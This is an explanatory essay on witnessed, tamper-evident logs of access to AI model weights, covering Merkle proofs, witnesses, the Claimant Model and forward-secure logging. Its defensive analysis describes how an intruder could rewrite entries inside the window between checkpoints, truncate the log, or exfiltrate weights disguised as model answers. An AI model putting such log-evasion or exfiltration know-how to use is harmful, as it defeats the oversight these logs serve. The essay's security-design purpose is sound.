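# Whose misbehavior a witnessed weight-access log exposes: intruders, insiders and the developer itself

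## What the log records and what its witnesses check

A weight-access log records every time a person or program accesses the weights of an AI model. The company that developed the model keeps the log, and outside organisations, called witnesses, hold short pieces of evidence that would show whether anyone changed it afterwards. Three parties could have something to hide from the log: an intruder who has broken into the company's systems, an insider who misuses access the company gave him, and the company itself, if it misstates the record to regulators or partners. How far the log can expose any of them depends on what it records and what the witnesses check.

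### Weights and weight access

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes them as billions of numbers that represent the model's knowledge. The weights of a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the best of its day, fill terabytes of storage, according to RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation that studied how to protect them.

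Model weights are worth stealing because they are expensive to make and cheap to run. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the finished weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. RAND estimated the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words of output, and the thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves. A company that runs its model on its own servers can filter requests and ban accounts, but once somebody else runs the model, "those safeguards are gone", as the computer scientist Justin Cappos told CBS News. He was speaking of models whose developers publish the weights on purpose, but the same is true of a stolen copy. The developer also can't get the copy back. RAND counted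 at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

A weight access is any event in which someone or something reads, copies, moves, decrypts or loads the weights. A developer that follows RAND's recommended controls stores the weights encrypted. When a program reads the stored file and writes a second copy elsewhere, the read and the write are separate accesses. The release of the decryption key should have its own entry, because an encrypted copy is useless without the key, and a thief may steal the file months before the key. Loading the weights onto the chips that will run them is another access. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending models against the most capable states, lists the kinds of work that need weights loaded this way: training, fine-tuning, inference (running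 the model to get answers) and research into the model's internal workings. The developer may also transfer a copy to a partner, such as a cloud company that serves the model to its own customers.

Some of these events are easy to miss. In the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, any transfer too large for the deliberately low-bandwidth network link out of a protected zone has to travel on encrypted physical media, so network monitors won't detect it. Others are hard to distinguish from routine traffic. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching a company's model registry, the internal catalogue from which engineers fetch models, for downloads far larger than a routine metadata lookup, and comparing them with spikes in outbound traffic.

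A weight-access log records a server loading the weights, but not the questions that customers then type into a chatbot. The server can answer thousands of people, perhaps over several days, after loading the weights once. This boundary is sensible, but it leaves a gap. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) deals with an attacker who smuggles the weights out in pieces, disguised as the model's ordinary answers. The log would miss this because it would only have an entry for the loading.

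Each event becomes one entry, which might record that a named service account loaded a named version of a model onto a named cluster at 14:02, under a named approval. The developer also keeps a custody record of how many copies exist, where they are and who can open them. The entries should match this record. For example, if there were three copies and the log shows a transfer that gave a partner another, the custody record should list four. The two are easier to compare when the weights are held in fewer locations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends confining a model's weights to a small number of sites, perhaps the data center that trained it and a few others, under security that another party can verify.

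### From a single hash to a tree

An outsider has no reason to believe an ordinary log file, since whoever controls the file can edit it. The solution starts with a cryptographic hash function, which turns a message of any length into a short fixed-length value, called its hash, in such a way that nobody can in practice find two messages with the same hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits whether the input is one line or a terabyte. Someone who holds a file's hash can later detect any change to the file by computing the hash again. This check is reliable only until someone finds a practical way to produce two messages with the same hash. Researchers did this for an older function, SHA-1, in 2017, as *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) notes. That paper also explains in detail the log design described below.

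The simplest way to protect a sequence of entries is to chain their hashes. Each entry's hash covers both the entry and the previous hash, so changing any entry alters every later hash. This gives no protection if the chain is kept in only one place. *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes a tool for recording AI-assisted work, acknowledges that someone who controls its storage could change an entry and recompute the whole chain, and that the defence is to keep the latest hash outside that storage. A plain chain is also cumbersome to check, because to prove that one entry belongs to it, the developer has to supply the previous hash and every later entry.

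A Merkle tree shortens the proof. In a log of eight entries, let h1 through h8 be the hashes of entries 1 through 8 under a hash function H. Hashing these values in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, and so on, leaves a single value called the root.

```
                    R8 = H(h1234, h5678)
                   /                    \
       h1234 = H(h12, h34)       h5678 = H(h56, h78)
          /          \              /          \
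        h12          h34          h56          h78
       /   \        /   \        /   \        /   \
      h1   h2      h3   h4      h5   h6      h7   h8
```

Suppose an outsider holds R8 and the developer shows him entry 5. To prove that the entry is in the log, the developer supplies three hashes: h6, h78 and h1234. The outsider does the rest himself:

```
h5    = H(entry 5)
h56   = H(h5, h6)
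h5678 = H(h56, h78)
result = H(h1234, h5678)      must equal R8
```

If the result equals R8, the log that R8 stands for contains entry 5, word for word. These three hashes are the inclusion proof. The outsider learns nothing about the contents of the other seven entries, and the proof grows by only one hash each time the log doubles. The certificate authority Let's Encrypt runs a public log, of a different kind but with the same design, that closed at 144,660,325 entries. An inclusion proof there takes at most 28 hashes, less than a kilobyte.

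The second proof, called a consistency proof, checks the log against an earlier version of itself. Suppose the outsider visited when the log had four entries and kept the root of that smaller tree, R4, which is h1234 in the diagram. To prove that the eight-entry log still contains the first four entries unchanged and in order, the developer has to supply only h5678. The outsider computes H(R4, h5678) and compares it with R8. If the developer has altered entry 3 since the earlier visit, h3 changes, and so do h34, h1234 and the new root. The developer would then need a value that gives the new root when hashed with the old R4. Finding one means finding two different inputs with the same hash, which the hash function rules out.

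The four-entry case is simple because the first four entries fill exactly half of the tree. If the outsider had kept the root at six entries, R6 = H(h1234, h56), the developer would send h1234, h56 and h78. The outsider would rebuild R6 from h1234 and h56, check it against the value he kept, and then rebuild R8 from all three hashes. For any two lengths, the hashes that make up the old root must also go into the new one.

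In practice, the developer hands out a checkpoint, a short signed statement of the log's name, length and root hash. Because of the signature, a developer that issues two checkpoints that cannot both be true cannot disown them, except by claiming that somebody had taken over its systems entirely. The public format specification, *tlog checkpoint*, accordingly forbids a log from ever signing a checkpoint that is inconsistent with an earlier one.

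### What a witness does with a checkpoint

The outsider who keeps old roots and asks for consistency proofs is doing a witness's job. Witnesses do it automatically, and *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* specifies a procedure that lets any log work with any witness. The developer sends the witness the log's length at the last checkpoint that witness signed, a consistency proof from that length, and the new checkpoint.

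The witness first rejects any checkpoint that names a log it does not know or that none of the log's trusted keys has signed. Then it checks that the developer's proof starts from the length it last signed. If the developer offers a proof from length 4 and the witness last signed at length 6, the witness replies "6" and signs nothing. The scheme depends on this check, because a developer who had rewritten entry 5 could still give a valid proof from length 4, where the first four entries are intact, but not from length 6.

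Next the witness verifies the consistency proof, and if the two lengths are equal, it requires the root hashes to be equal too. It also rejects a checkpoint shorter than the old length, so a developer cannot cut off the end of the log. If these checks pass, the witness stores the new checkpoint and only then returns its own signature, called a cosignature, with the time attached. The comparison and the storing must form one indivisible step. Otherwise, the witness could approve lengths 8 and 10 in overlapping requests, store 10, and then overwrite it with 8. It would then have no record of the last two entries, and the developer could replace them.

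When a proof fails, the witness may keep the rejected checkpoint, because two contradictory checkpoints signed by the developer could be evidence of misconduct. A faulty proof alone is weaker evidence, since a software error could produce one.

According to *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, a cosignature states only that, at the given time, the longest consistent version of the log that the witness had seen had this root hash. In 2022, developers on the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that logs signatures, argued over whether a single cosignature is a claim about the log at all or only about the witness's memory. One participant answered that the claim about the log is clearest with two cosignatures by the same witness, which establish that the longer log still contains everything in the shorter one. A regulator who holds a cosigned checkpoint and an inclusion proof can verify an entry offline,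 without contacting the developer or the witness.

The witness never sees an entry. It handles lengths, hashes and signatures, and *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, from transparency.dev, a site for builders of such logs, stresses that witnesses do not concern themselves with contents. A separate reviewer has to read the entries and judge them. This separation is useful for a weight-access log because its entries name employees, machines and partner sites that no developer would want to publish. Some information still leaks. Every checkpoint reveals the log's length, so a witness can track how quickly accesses accumulate. A consistency proof can also contain the hash of a single entry, and if entries are short and predictable, someone could guess the text and test the guess against the hash. Adding a random value to each entry before hashing prevents this.

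Each witness knows only what the developer sent it. A developer could keep two versions of the log, one with an awkward entry and one without, and send checkpoints of each to a different party. Both versions would only ever grow, so both parties would find every proof valid. This is called a split view, or equivocation in the IETF's *SCITT Architecture* (2024), a draft from the body that writes internet standards. The deception is hard to keep up. As *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* points out, the operator has to serve the false version to its victim forever, and if the two parties ever compare checkpoints of the same length, two different root hashes, both signed by the operator, prove the deception. One witness can therefore establish that the log it sees only grows, but ruling out a split view takes several witnesses whose cosignatures a reader can count.

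### Where the design comes from, and its limit

The design grew out of a failure in web security. Browsers trust a website because a company called a certificate authority has vouched for it. In 2011, according to the encyclopedia article *Certificate Transparency*, attackers compromised one such authority, DigiNotar, which began issuing malicious certificates. Work on Certificate Transparency, a system of public certificate logs, began in response. Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper combined two existing techniques: the tree Ralph Merkle had described in his 1979 doctoral thesis, and the method Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach had shown in 2009 for proving that one tree extends another. Their specification appeared in 2013 as RFC 6962. Chrome and Safari enforce the system by requiring at least two signed promises from logs to include a site's certificate, as transparency.dev's *Certificate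 Transparency* explains. The IETF's *SCITT Architecture* (2026) generalises the approach to other kinds of record.

A weight-access log uses the same mathematics as a certificate log, but no browsers enforce its use. A certificate is of little use to its owner unless a log has promised to include it, whereas copied weights run just as well without an entry. Certificate authorities submit certificates to logs that other organisations often run, but a developer would write the entries in its own log and sign the checkpoints. The IETF (2026) draft for logs of this type explicitly assumes that one party does both.

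The proofs show that nobody altered an entry after a witness cosigned a checkpoint covering it. They do not show that every weight access was logged or that each entry was true when written, and this limit is the same for intruders, insiders and the developer.

### Whether anyone runs one

As of October 2026, the witnessed weight-access log is a proposal in the literature on weight security. The closest standards, surveys and research papers give no example of a frontier developer running one with outside witnesses. One may still exist, because developers have reasons to keep such arrangements private. RAND acknowledged in 2024 that AI companies hold security information they cannot responsibly share.

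Developers' safety policies promise to secure the weights against increasingly sophisticated thieves as models become more dangerous, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares them. A company could honour that promise and still keep its access records in a file that only its own staff can check. In August 2026 RAND published 262 security controls for weights in *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, which are aimed at organised cybercrime and insiders, not at a developer that misstates its own record. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires two people to approve sensitive operations on weights, at least one of them from the most heavily vetted group of staff. Its ten families of controls do not include audit and accountability, the family that covers logging in the American government catalogue on which the draft builds. This first version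 deliberately covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so little can be concluded from the omission.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* contains the closest published design. It suggests one Merkle tree over a model's saved versions and another over its answers, with a trusted logging device signing the hashes. Systems that refer to either tree would keep the hashes they encounter and periodically check that the tree still contains them. This is a simple form of witnessing, but the design would allow the developer to own all of those systems.

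A shortage of witnesses does not explain the gap. Transparency.dev reports that custodians hold 15 small dedicated witness devices, built to serve logs of any content. The earlier network from which they developed covered logs for software packages, firmware and Android. A single team, TrustFabric, is behind all 15 devices, which limits their independence. According to transparency.dev, the team also offers public test witnesses to which any log operator can apply, and is still preparing its production service.

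## What it takes for a log to expose someone

Engineers call such a log tamper-evident, meaning that anyone who checks it can see later changes. That description is incomplete unless it specifies whose tampering would show. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025), for example, deals with an outsider who breaks into a computer and gains root access, or full control of the machine. The computer records the break-in during the short interval before he has that control, and it overwrites the signing keys for those entries before he can reach them. By the paper's definition, the log counts as unaltered even if he rewrites every later entry. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a log for AI agents, has the same limit. After somebody takes over the machine, changes to older entries will still show, but new entries are not guaranteed to be true.

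This is a reasonable promise to make about an outsider, who gains control only after logging has begun. It is of little use against the company that owns the machine, which has had full control since the first entry. *AuditWeave* assumes that whoever records the events does so honestly, which no regulator could assume about a suspect. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) identifies the same problem in AI agents, since the agent under evaluation may also be the component that reports what it did. A developer that keeps its own weight-access log likewise reports on its own conduct.

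Where the checkpoints must be kept also depends on who the suspect is. According to the *Claimant Model*, part of the documentation for Trillian, an open-source package for running such logs, an entry is tamper-evident only if a checkpoint covering it is available from a different security domain than the log, meaning one not controlled by whoever controls the log. A separate server elsewhere in the company might be enough to expose an intruder who cannot reach it, but exposing the developer requires checkpoints kept outside the company.

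### Noticing, attributing and proving

Suppose a witness cosigned a developer's log at 500 entries, and the next checkpoint, at 510, comes with a consistency proof that fails. The failure shows that something is wrong, but not who is responsible. An intruder, an administrator or the company's management may have rewritten entry 480, and the hashes would look the same in each case. It may also have been an accident. Trillian's *Claimant Model In-Depth* lists software bugs and human error among the reasons an organisation might issue a false statement, along with greed, a disloyal employee, coercion and stolen keys. To find the cause, investigators need evidence from outside the hash tree, such as a record of who logged in to the server that week.

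Proving the change to a third party, such as a regulator who was not watching, takes more than the signed checkpoints, because two checkpoints of different lengths do not obviously contradict each other. Someone has to produce entry 480 from each version, with an inclusion proof for each. The witness cannot do this because it never saw the entries. With both entries and their proofs, anyone can verify that the developer's key signed two incompatible histories, but this does not show who was using the key.

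Some faults cannot be proved. Nobody can prove that a log refused to answer a request, for example, so judging such complaints will probably require human judgement, according to the Trillian documentation. Where proof exists, it must also be acceptable to the body that will judge it. Hicks (2023) notes in *SoK*, a survey of logs built for transparency, that a court will ask whether the evidence is admissible, which depends on how the parties authenticated, exchanged and stored the data. A witness may therefore detect an offence but be of no help in court if it discards the rejected checkpoint or cannot show where the checkpoint has been since.

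The hash tree may show no sign of an insider's theft, because he uses access the company gave him, the system records it correctly, and every witness cosigns. Certificate Transparency has the same gap. When a critic on its mailing list objected that comparing checkpoints does not detect fraudulent certificates, Laurie (2014), in *Threat model outline, attack model*, replied that it detects misbehaviour by logs, but agreed that the system does not help website owners who neither monitor the logs nor have somebody do it for them. An insider's theft could likewise go unnoticed in a correct log until a reviewer reads the entry and recognises it.

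### The Claimant Model

Engineers were designing new logs by copying Certificate Transparency, but differences in who does what could undermine the security of the copy. The Trillian project devised the Claimant Model to address this. In the model, a claimant makes a claim, and a believer relies on it to take an action he would not take if he knew it was false. A verifier can check the claim, and an arbiter acts when the verifier reports that it is false. For certificates, the claimant is the certificate authority, which claims that it is authorised to certify a given key for a given website. The browser is the believer, since it relies on this claim when it connects. Only the website's owner can verify the claim. The browser's maker is the arbiter, since it can remove the authority from its list of trusted authorities.

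One party may hold several of these roles. The model also requires that the claimant sign a statement of the claim, that a reader be able to reconstruct the claim from that statement without further context, and that the claim be falsifiable. An entry that gives only a ticket number from the developer's internal system fails the second requirement, because the developer can edit the ticket.

It is easy to forget the arbiter, the party that acts when someone finds a false claim in the log. Google TrustFabric's *A guide to applying the Claimant Model* describes a fictional phone maker that logs each software update in case somebody steals its signing key. The thief could log his malicious update too, so the company's security team has to check every entry. If nobody then acts on what the team finds, customers' phones will install the update anyway. Sigsum names no official arbiter for its software-signing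 log and relies on the damage that a false claim would do to a publisher's reputation.

For a weight-access log, the roles depend on the suspect:

| Role | Intruder | Insider | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The record is as the company's systems wrote it | I need the weights for the task named here | These are all the accesses, and every entry is true |
| Claimant | The developer in name, the intruder in fact | The employee or program asking for access | The developer |
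| Believer | The developer's security team | The developer | A regulator or partner |
| Verifier | The security team, using checkpoints that witnesses hold | A reviewer who knows what work the company assigned | An outside reviewer with evidence from elsewhere |
| Arbiter | The developer, which can shut the intruder out | The developer, or a court | The regulator, the partner or a court |

Against an intruder, the developer can fill nearly every role itself, much as the phone maker does. It wants to know whether its own record is accurate, and it can act on what it learns without convincing anyone else. Witnesses give it a safe place to keep checkpoints. The developer therefore mainly needs the log to help it notice the change, at least until it has to explain the incident to a regulator or an insurer.

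With an insider, the developer becomes the believer. An employee asks for the weights to run an evaluation, and the developer releases them because it believes his claim. Different people can check different parts of that claim. The identity system can check that the request came from his account, and his manager can check that somebody approved it, but it takes someone who knows the work to check whether he used the weights for the evaluation. transparency.dev's *How to design a verifiable system* gives the example of the log of software modules for the programming language Go, which is much easier to verify because anyone can check that each version appears only once. The wording of the claim also matters, because a reviewer could never refute "for research" but can check "to run evaluation 17 on cluster B" against the cluster.

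Weight access also differs from certificates in how safe it is to act before checking. The Trillian documentation distinguishes believers who act first and check later from those who wait for the result. A browser can reasonably act first because its maker can remove a bad authority afterwards. The developer cannot recall a stolen copy of the weights, so it has more reason to wait, for instance by withholding the decryption key until the request is in the log.

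When the developer is the suspect, it has to give up the other roles, including checking the log and deciding how to respond. No number of inclusion proofs can establish its claim that the log is complete, though a single proven access missing from the log refutes it. A developer might well design the log with intruders in mind and then offer it to a regulator, who would be accepting a system in which the suspect still holds those roles.

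### Kent's analysis of Certificate Transparency

An analysis of this kind already exists for Certificate Transparency. *Attack and Threat Model for Certificate Transparency* (Kent, 2018), an IETF draft, starts with a bogus certificate, one that the website's rightful owner never authorised. Kent asks whether the certificate authority issued it maliciously or was itself a victim, whether anyone logged it, and whether the log and the monitors, which read logs on behalf of website owners, behave honestly.

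The system works best when the authority is a victim, somebody has logged the certificate and the log is honest. A monitor finds the entry and alerts the website's owner, who asks the authority to revoke the certificate. The authority may learn of the certificate only through the log, since an attacker who broke into its systems may have left no record there.

If the authority is malicious, the monitor finds the same entry, but the owner has to ask that same authority for a remedy. The authority might cite legal concerns or demand more proof. Or it might revoke the certificate publicly while telling the targeted browser that the certificate is still good. Kent observes that no component of Certificate Transparency is responsible for detecting this deception.

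Kent finds further gaps when the log or a monitor misbehaves. A log can hide an entry by showing a split view, and he doubted that the mechanisms then available for detecting one would be effective. Nothing in the design detects a monitor that keeps quiet, so he suggests that owners use more than one. If nobody logs the certificate, even an honest log and honest monitors can't expose it, because there is no entry. In that case, the remaining pressure on the authority comes from browsers that refuse unlogged certificates.

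Kent expected each new use of the technique to need its own attack model, though most of the elements would carry over. The silent monitor carries over as a reviewer who depends on the developer for his fees and decides not to report a suspicious entry. Cosignatures would not reveal that either. Kent also warns that a monitor should not take its list of valid certificates from the authority it is watching, because it would then miss the authority's own wrongdoing, and the same applies here. A reviewer who compares the log with the developer's custody record may catch an insider, but he will not catch a developer that has falsified both.

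The main difference is that a malicious certificate authority often needs the help of a log that somebody else runs, whereas the developer runs its own log and needs no accomplice. Kent considers certificate log entries useful in investigations because a third party supplies their timestamps, provided that party is not colluding. In a weight-access log, the developer supplies the time in each entry. The only independent time is the cosignature's, which shows that the entry existed by then but not when the access took place.

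### Protecting the innocent

Kent also describes how an honest log operator could look guilty. Someone who steals the log's signing key can run what he calls an evil twin, which signs promises and checkpoints that the real log never issued. An auditor who compares the two will see a split view and may conclude that the honest operator is a fraud. Other parties could then shun the log until it has to shut down. A scheme for exposing misconduct must therefore also ensure that nobody can frame an honest party. Hicks calls this non-frameability and credits Chase and Meiklejohn's *Transparency Overlays and Applications* (2016) with the proof that Certificate Transparency satisfies it.

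*Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency* (Dowling, Günther and colleagues, 2016) gives its own proof. It lists fourteen threats, drawing on an earlier version of Kent's draft, and models two directly: a log that shows different versions to different parties, and a monitor that falsely accuses an honest log. It leaves out threats in which somebody fails to act, because cryptography cannot force anyone to log a certificate or report a crime.

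Their test for framing turns on the signed promise that a certificate log gives when it accepts a certificate, to include it within a fixed period D. The accuser may interact with an honest log as much as he likes. He can ask for promises, have entries added and request proofs. He succeeds if he can then produce three things:

```
a promise      for entry e, dated t, with the log's signature
a checkpoint   with root R, dated t + D or later, with the log's signature
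a list         that hashes to R and does not contain e
```

An honest log has included e by the date of the checkpoint. The accuser must therefore have either found a different list with the same root, which requires two inputs with the same hash, or forged the log's signature on the promise or the checkpoint. A sound hash function and a sound signature scheme rule out both.

The proof assumes that only the developer has the log's signing key. An intruder who copies the key can frame the developer, so a guilty developer can also blame an intruder. Checkpoints alone are not enough to distinguish these cases.

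A weight-access log may also lack the promise the test depends on, since the developer writes its own entries and need not promise anyone anything. Without one, neither side has a signed document to settle a partner's complaint that a transfer is missing from the log. The developer could give the partner a receipt when it hands over the weights. *Claimant Model In-Depth* advises against signed promises as a default, because someone then has to check that the operator kept each one. An inclusion proof against a cosigned checkpoint would be a better receipt than a signed promise, since it shows that the entry is already in the log.

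Dowling and colleagues protect the log's operator, but in this setting an employee may have more to fear. The developer could write a false entry stating that he copied the weights, and the witnesses would cosign it like any other. Hicks cites Horizon, an accounting system linked to one of Britain's biggest miscarriages of justice, as an example of a system whose operator can exploit its control over information. The Trillian documentation says an operator can rely on the checkpoint's signature instead of signing each statement only when the claimant and the operator are the same party and the same people rely on both. An employee's request for access does not meet that condition, so he should sign it himself with a key that the developer cannot use.

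### What each suspect controls

The most important power is control over the creation of entries. Hicks concludes that once the cryptography is sound, the remaining threat in the logging itself is whoever decides what goes into the log. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, an attacker with this power over a log of a model's answers can leave an answer out, or log what the model would ordinarily have written instead of what was actually sent out. Weight accesses can be omitted or falsely recorded in the same way.

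The categories overlap. An intruder who steals an employee's password gets that employee's access, and an employee who administers the log server can do much of what an intruder could do to it. The table gives the usual case and the main exceptions.

| | Intruder | Insider | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log host | Yes, if his break-in reaches it | No, unless he administers it | Yes |
| Signing key | Only if he steals it or can make the host sign for him | No, unless his job includes managing it | Yes |
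| Creation of entries | From the time he controls the logging system | He supplies the stated purpose; the system records the rest | Yes, including whether an entry exists |
| Granted access | None of his own, but he may steal someone's | Yes, within the limits the developer set | Decides who has it |
| Choice of witnesses | No | No, unless he runs the log | Yes, unless a regulator or partner chooses them |
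| Readers | No, though he may block or mislead them | No, unless he is one of them | Decides who may read, unless law or contract does |

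## The outside intruder who edits the record

When the suspect is an outside intruder, the developer and the people who check its log are on the same side. The developer is honest, and its systems write true entries until the intruder takes control of them. He has copied the weights, or is about to, and wants to leave no trace. If the developer learns of the theft, it can warn its partners and the authorities and fix the weakness he used to get in. Otherwise, he can come back for the next model. He might also alter entries to blame somebody else, which Yavuz, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *Efficient, Compromise Resilient and Append-only Cryptographic Schemes for Secure Audit Logging*, count among the things an experienced attacker may do.

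An intruder compromises a machine when he gains control of it, and the machine that matters here is the one that writes the log. An intruder who has only stolen an employee's password may never control that machine, in which case the log will record his accesses under the employee's name.

### A key that changes with every entry

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, designed a log for a machine that somebody might take over, such as an electronic wallet that connects to its bank only occasionally. When the machine starts the log, it shares a secret key, A0, with a trusted server. In a weight-access log, the machine would be the developer's log server, and the trusted server would be somewhere the intruder is unlikely to reach. Leaving encryption aside for the moment, the log server takes these steps when it writes, say, entry 40:

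```
Y40 = H(Y39, entry 40)      a chained hash over all entries so far
Z40 = MAC(A40, Y40)         a tag that requires the current key
A41 = H(A40)                the key for the next entry
erase A40
```

A MAC, or message authentication code, is a short tag that nobody can compute without the key. The log server stores the entry along with Y40 and Z40, and the only key it keeps is the new one, A41.

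Suppose that entry 40 records the theft and that the intruder takes over the log server just after entry 42. He finds all the entries and the key A43. To replace entry 40 with something harmless, he needs a tag made with A40, but getting A40 from A43 would mean running the hash function backwards, which nobody can do in practice. The trusted server still has A0, so it can hash forwards to every key and check every tag. The intruder also can't remove entry 40 alone, because the tags on entries 41 and 42 cover it, though he can delete all three entries without replacing them.

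The log server also encrypts each entry with a key derived from that entry's A, and erases that key too. The intruder therefore can't read older entries, which in a weight-access log could reveal where the other copies are and who can open them. The trusted server can give a reviewer the decryption keys for selected entries, which let the reviewer read those entries but not change them undetected.

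An intruder might delete the whole log and claim that the machine never managed to start one. To prevent this, the log server must get the trusted server's confirmation of A0 at the start. If none arrives, it records the failure and closes the log. When the log ends normally, the log server writes a final entry and destroys the last key, so somebody who breaks in later cannot cut the log short and add a false ending.

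### Where the protection ends

After the compromise, the intruder controls what the log server writes. Schneier and Kelsey accept this as a limit on any security measure. The intruder may leave the old entries alone and keep the log running without recording his own accesses. He could also record a fake break-in hours after the real one, so that investigators would look at the wrong period.

The order of events therefore matters. If the intruder copies the weights before taking over the log server, the log will contain an entry for the theft that he can't alter unnoticed. If he takes over the log server first, the entry may never exist. In Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), a report on 661 incidents the security company handled between November 2024 and October 2025, intruders took a median of 3.4 hours to go after Active Directory, the service that manages accounts across a Windows network.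 Stolen data typically left a little over three days after the attack began. Most of these intruders would have had time to reach a log server that accepted accounts from that directory. A developer can make it more likely that the theft is logged before the server is taken over by giving the server separate accounts and administrators.

The boundary also falls slightly before the compromise. If the intruder gains control after the server has written entry 42 but before it has replaced the key, he learns A42 and can forge that entry. The last entry before a takeover may well be the one that records the break-in.

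Yavuz and colleagues identify another weakness, which they call truncation. The intruder deletes the newest entries, 40 to 42, and leaves a shorter log in which every remaining tag is valid. Schneier and Kelsey expect the trusted server to detect this, since nobody can extend the log from entry 39 without A40. But if the log server stops communicating, it may look as though it crashed after entry 39. The trusted server can rule out a crash at that point only if it has a record of how long the log was, for example from a checkpoint. Only the trusted server can check the tags, so an intruder who delays its contact with the log server also delays detection. Yavuz and colleagues propose signatures that anyone can verify and that become invalid if somebody cuts off the end of the log.

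*Agent Flight Recorder*, the log for AI agents described earlier, takes its boundary from Schneier and Kelsey but protects fewer of the entries written before a takeover. It links entries with ordinary hashes that need no secret key. After each batch of entries, it publishes the batch's root on a public blockchain, which acts as the witness. An intruder who takes over in the middle of a batch can rewrite everything since the last published root and recompute the hashes. Under Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, he could only delete those entries. The paper calls this interval the compromise window and says that publishing more often shortens but does not eliminate it.

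Its tests illustrate why hashes of the log have to be published outside the machine. The experimenters edited a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions. The hash chain alone detected nine of the ten edits and missed the one to the final event, because no later hash covered it. Hashing the events in batches detected all ten. But when the experimenters replaced part of the log with a complete alternative version, only the published roots revealed the change. An intruder with full control would choose that method, so the last result is the most relevant to a weight-access log.

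### The exposure window

In a witnessed weight-access log without changing keys, an intruder can rewrite entries made between the last cosigned checkpoint and the compromise. Suppose the developer sends witnesses a checkpoint every 10 minutes and records 3 weight accesses a minute. If the witnesses cosign at 14:00 and the intruder takes over at 14:07, he can rewrite the 21 entries made in between. At 14:10 the log server can still prove that the log contains every entry covered by the 14:00 checkpoint, so the witnesses cosign the altered version. If he instead changes an entry from 13:55, the proof at 14:10 fails.

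At worst, he takes over just before the next checkpoint and can change 30 entries. If he is equally likely to arrive at any time, the average is 15. The same calculation for other intervals, still at 3 accesses a minute, gives:

| Checkpoint interval | Most entries exposed | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3 | 1.5 |
| 10 minutes | 30 | 15 |
| 1 hour | 180 | 90 |
| 1 day | 4,320 | 2,160 |

These averages overstate the log's protection, because an intruder can choose when to arrive. If he knows the schedule, he can copy the weights just after a checkpoint and have almost the full 10 minutes to seize the log server. The number of entries in the window also matters less than whether the theft is among them. Even if there is only one access in the window, as there may be at night, it could be his.

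Shorter intervals cost little. *Agent Flight Recorder* estimates that publishing 100,000 events on a low-cost blockchain would cost $2.30 in fees in batches of 100 and $22.95 in batches of 10. At one event a second, the compromise window would be 100 seconds with the larger batches and 10 seconds with the smaller ones. Witnesses don't need a blockchain, and a cosignature takes only a short exchange of messages.

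For the accesses that matter most, the developer can remove the window in which an intruder could edit an entry unnoticed. It already has reason to withhold the decryption key until the request is in the log, and it can instead withhold the key until a cosigned checkpoint covers the entry. An intruder who seizes the log server after that can't change the entry unnoticed. This delays each release slightly, and nobody could decrypt the weights while the witnesses were unreachable. A developer would probably accept this for copying weights to a new site, but might not for restarting a server that customers are using.

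Without such a rule, an outage gives the intruder more entries to edit. If no witness answers between 14:00 and 16:00, he can edit two hours of entries. He may be able to cause the outage himself by blocking the log server's outgoing connections, so a missed checkpoint should raise an alarm.

### Why a hash is not enough

If the intruder changes an older entry and the next consistency proof fails, the developer knows that somebody has altered the log, but the witnesses can't tell it what the entry used to say. They hold only root hashes, and the random value added to each entry before hashing prevents anyone from guessing the text.

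Old checkpoints can at least narrow the search for the altered entry. Suppose the log had 970 entries at 13:50 and 1,000 at 14:00, and somebody kept both checkpoints. The developer recomputes both roots from the damaged log. If the root of the first 970 entries matches its checkpoint but the root of the first 1,000 doesn't, the altered entry is between 971 and 1,000. A witness only has to keep the latest checkpoint it signed, so the developer needs to arrange for someone outside to keep the earlier ones.

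To recover the entry itself, the developer needs a copy that was out of the intruder's reach before he arrived. *Agent Flight Recorder* acknowledges that if the event records vanish and nobody holds another copy, the published root proves only that a log existed. The log server should send each entry to the off-site copy as soon as it writes it, using an account that can add entries but can't delete them. If the copy and the live log later disagree, the developer can identify the original by checking which one hashes to the root in the cosigned checkpoint.

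Schneier and Kelsey note that a machine with a fast, reliable connection to a trusted server could send its entries there and would not need their scheme. A weight-access log nearly meets this condition. At 3 accesses a minute, it gains 4,320 entries a day, or about 2.2 megabytes if each entry is 512 bytes, as events were in the tests of Agent Flight Recorder. But Yavuz and colleagues point out that nobody can guarantee timely delivery while an attacker interferes with the connection. Changing keys complements sending entries promptly because it would protect those still waiting on the log server from forgery, though not from deletion.

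Cryptography can't prevent deletion, as Schneier and Kelsey note. Preventing it takes hardware that can't erase, such as a write-once disk or a printer. The astronomer Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a computer on his network to record an intruder. Yavuz and colleagues say write-once storage systems have had flaws because they rely on software and simple switches that an insider might misuse.

### DigiNotar

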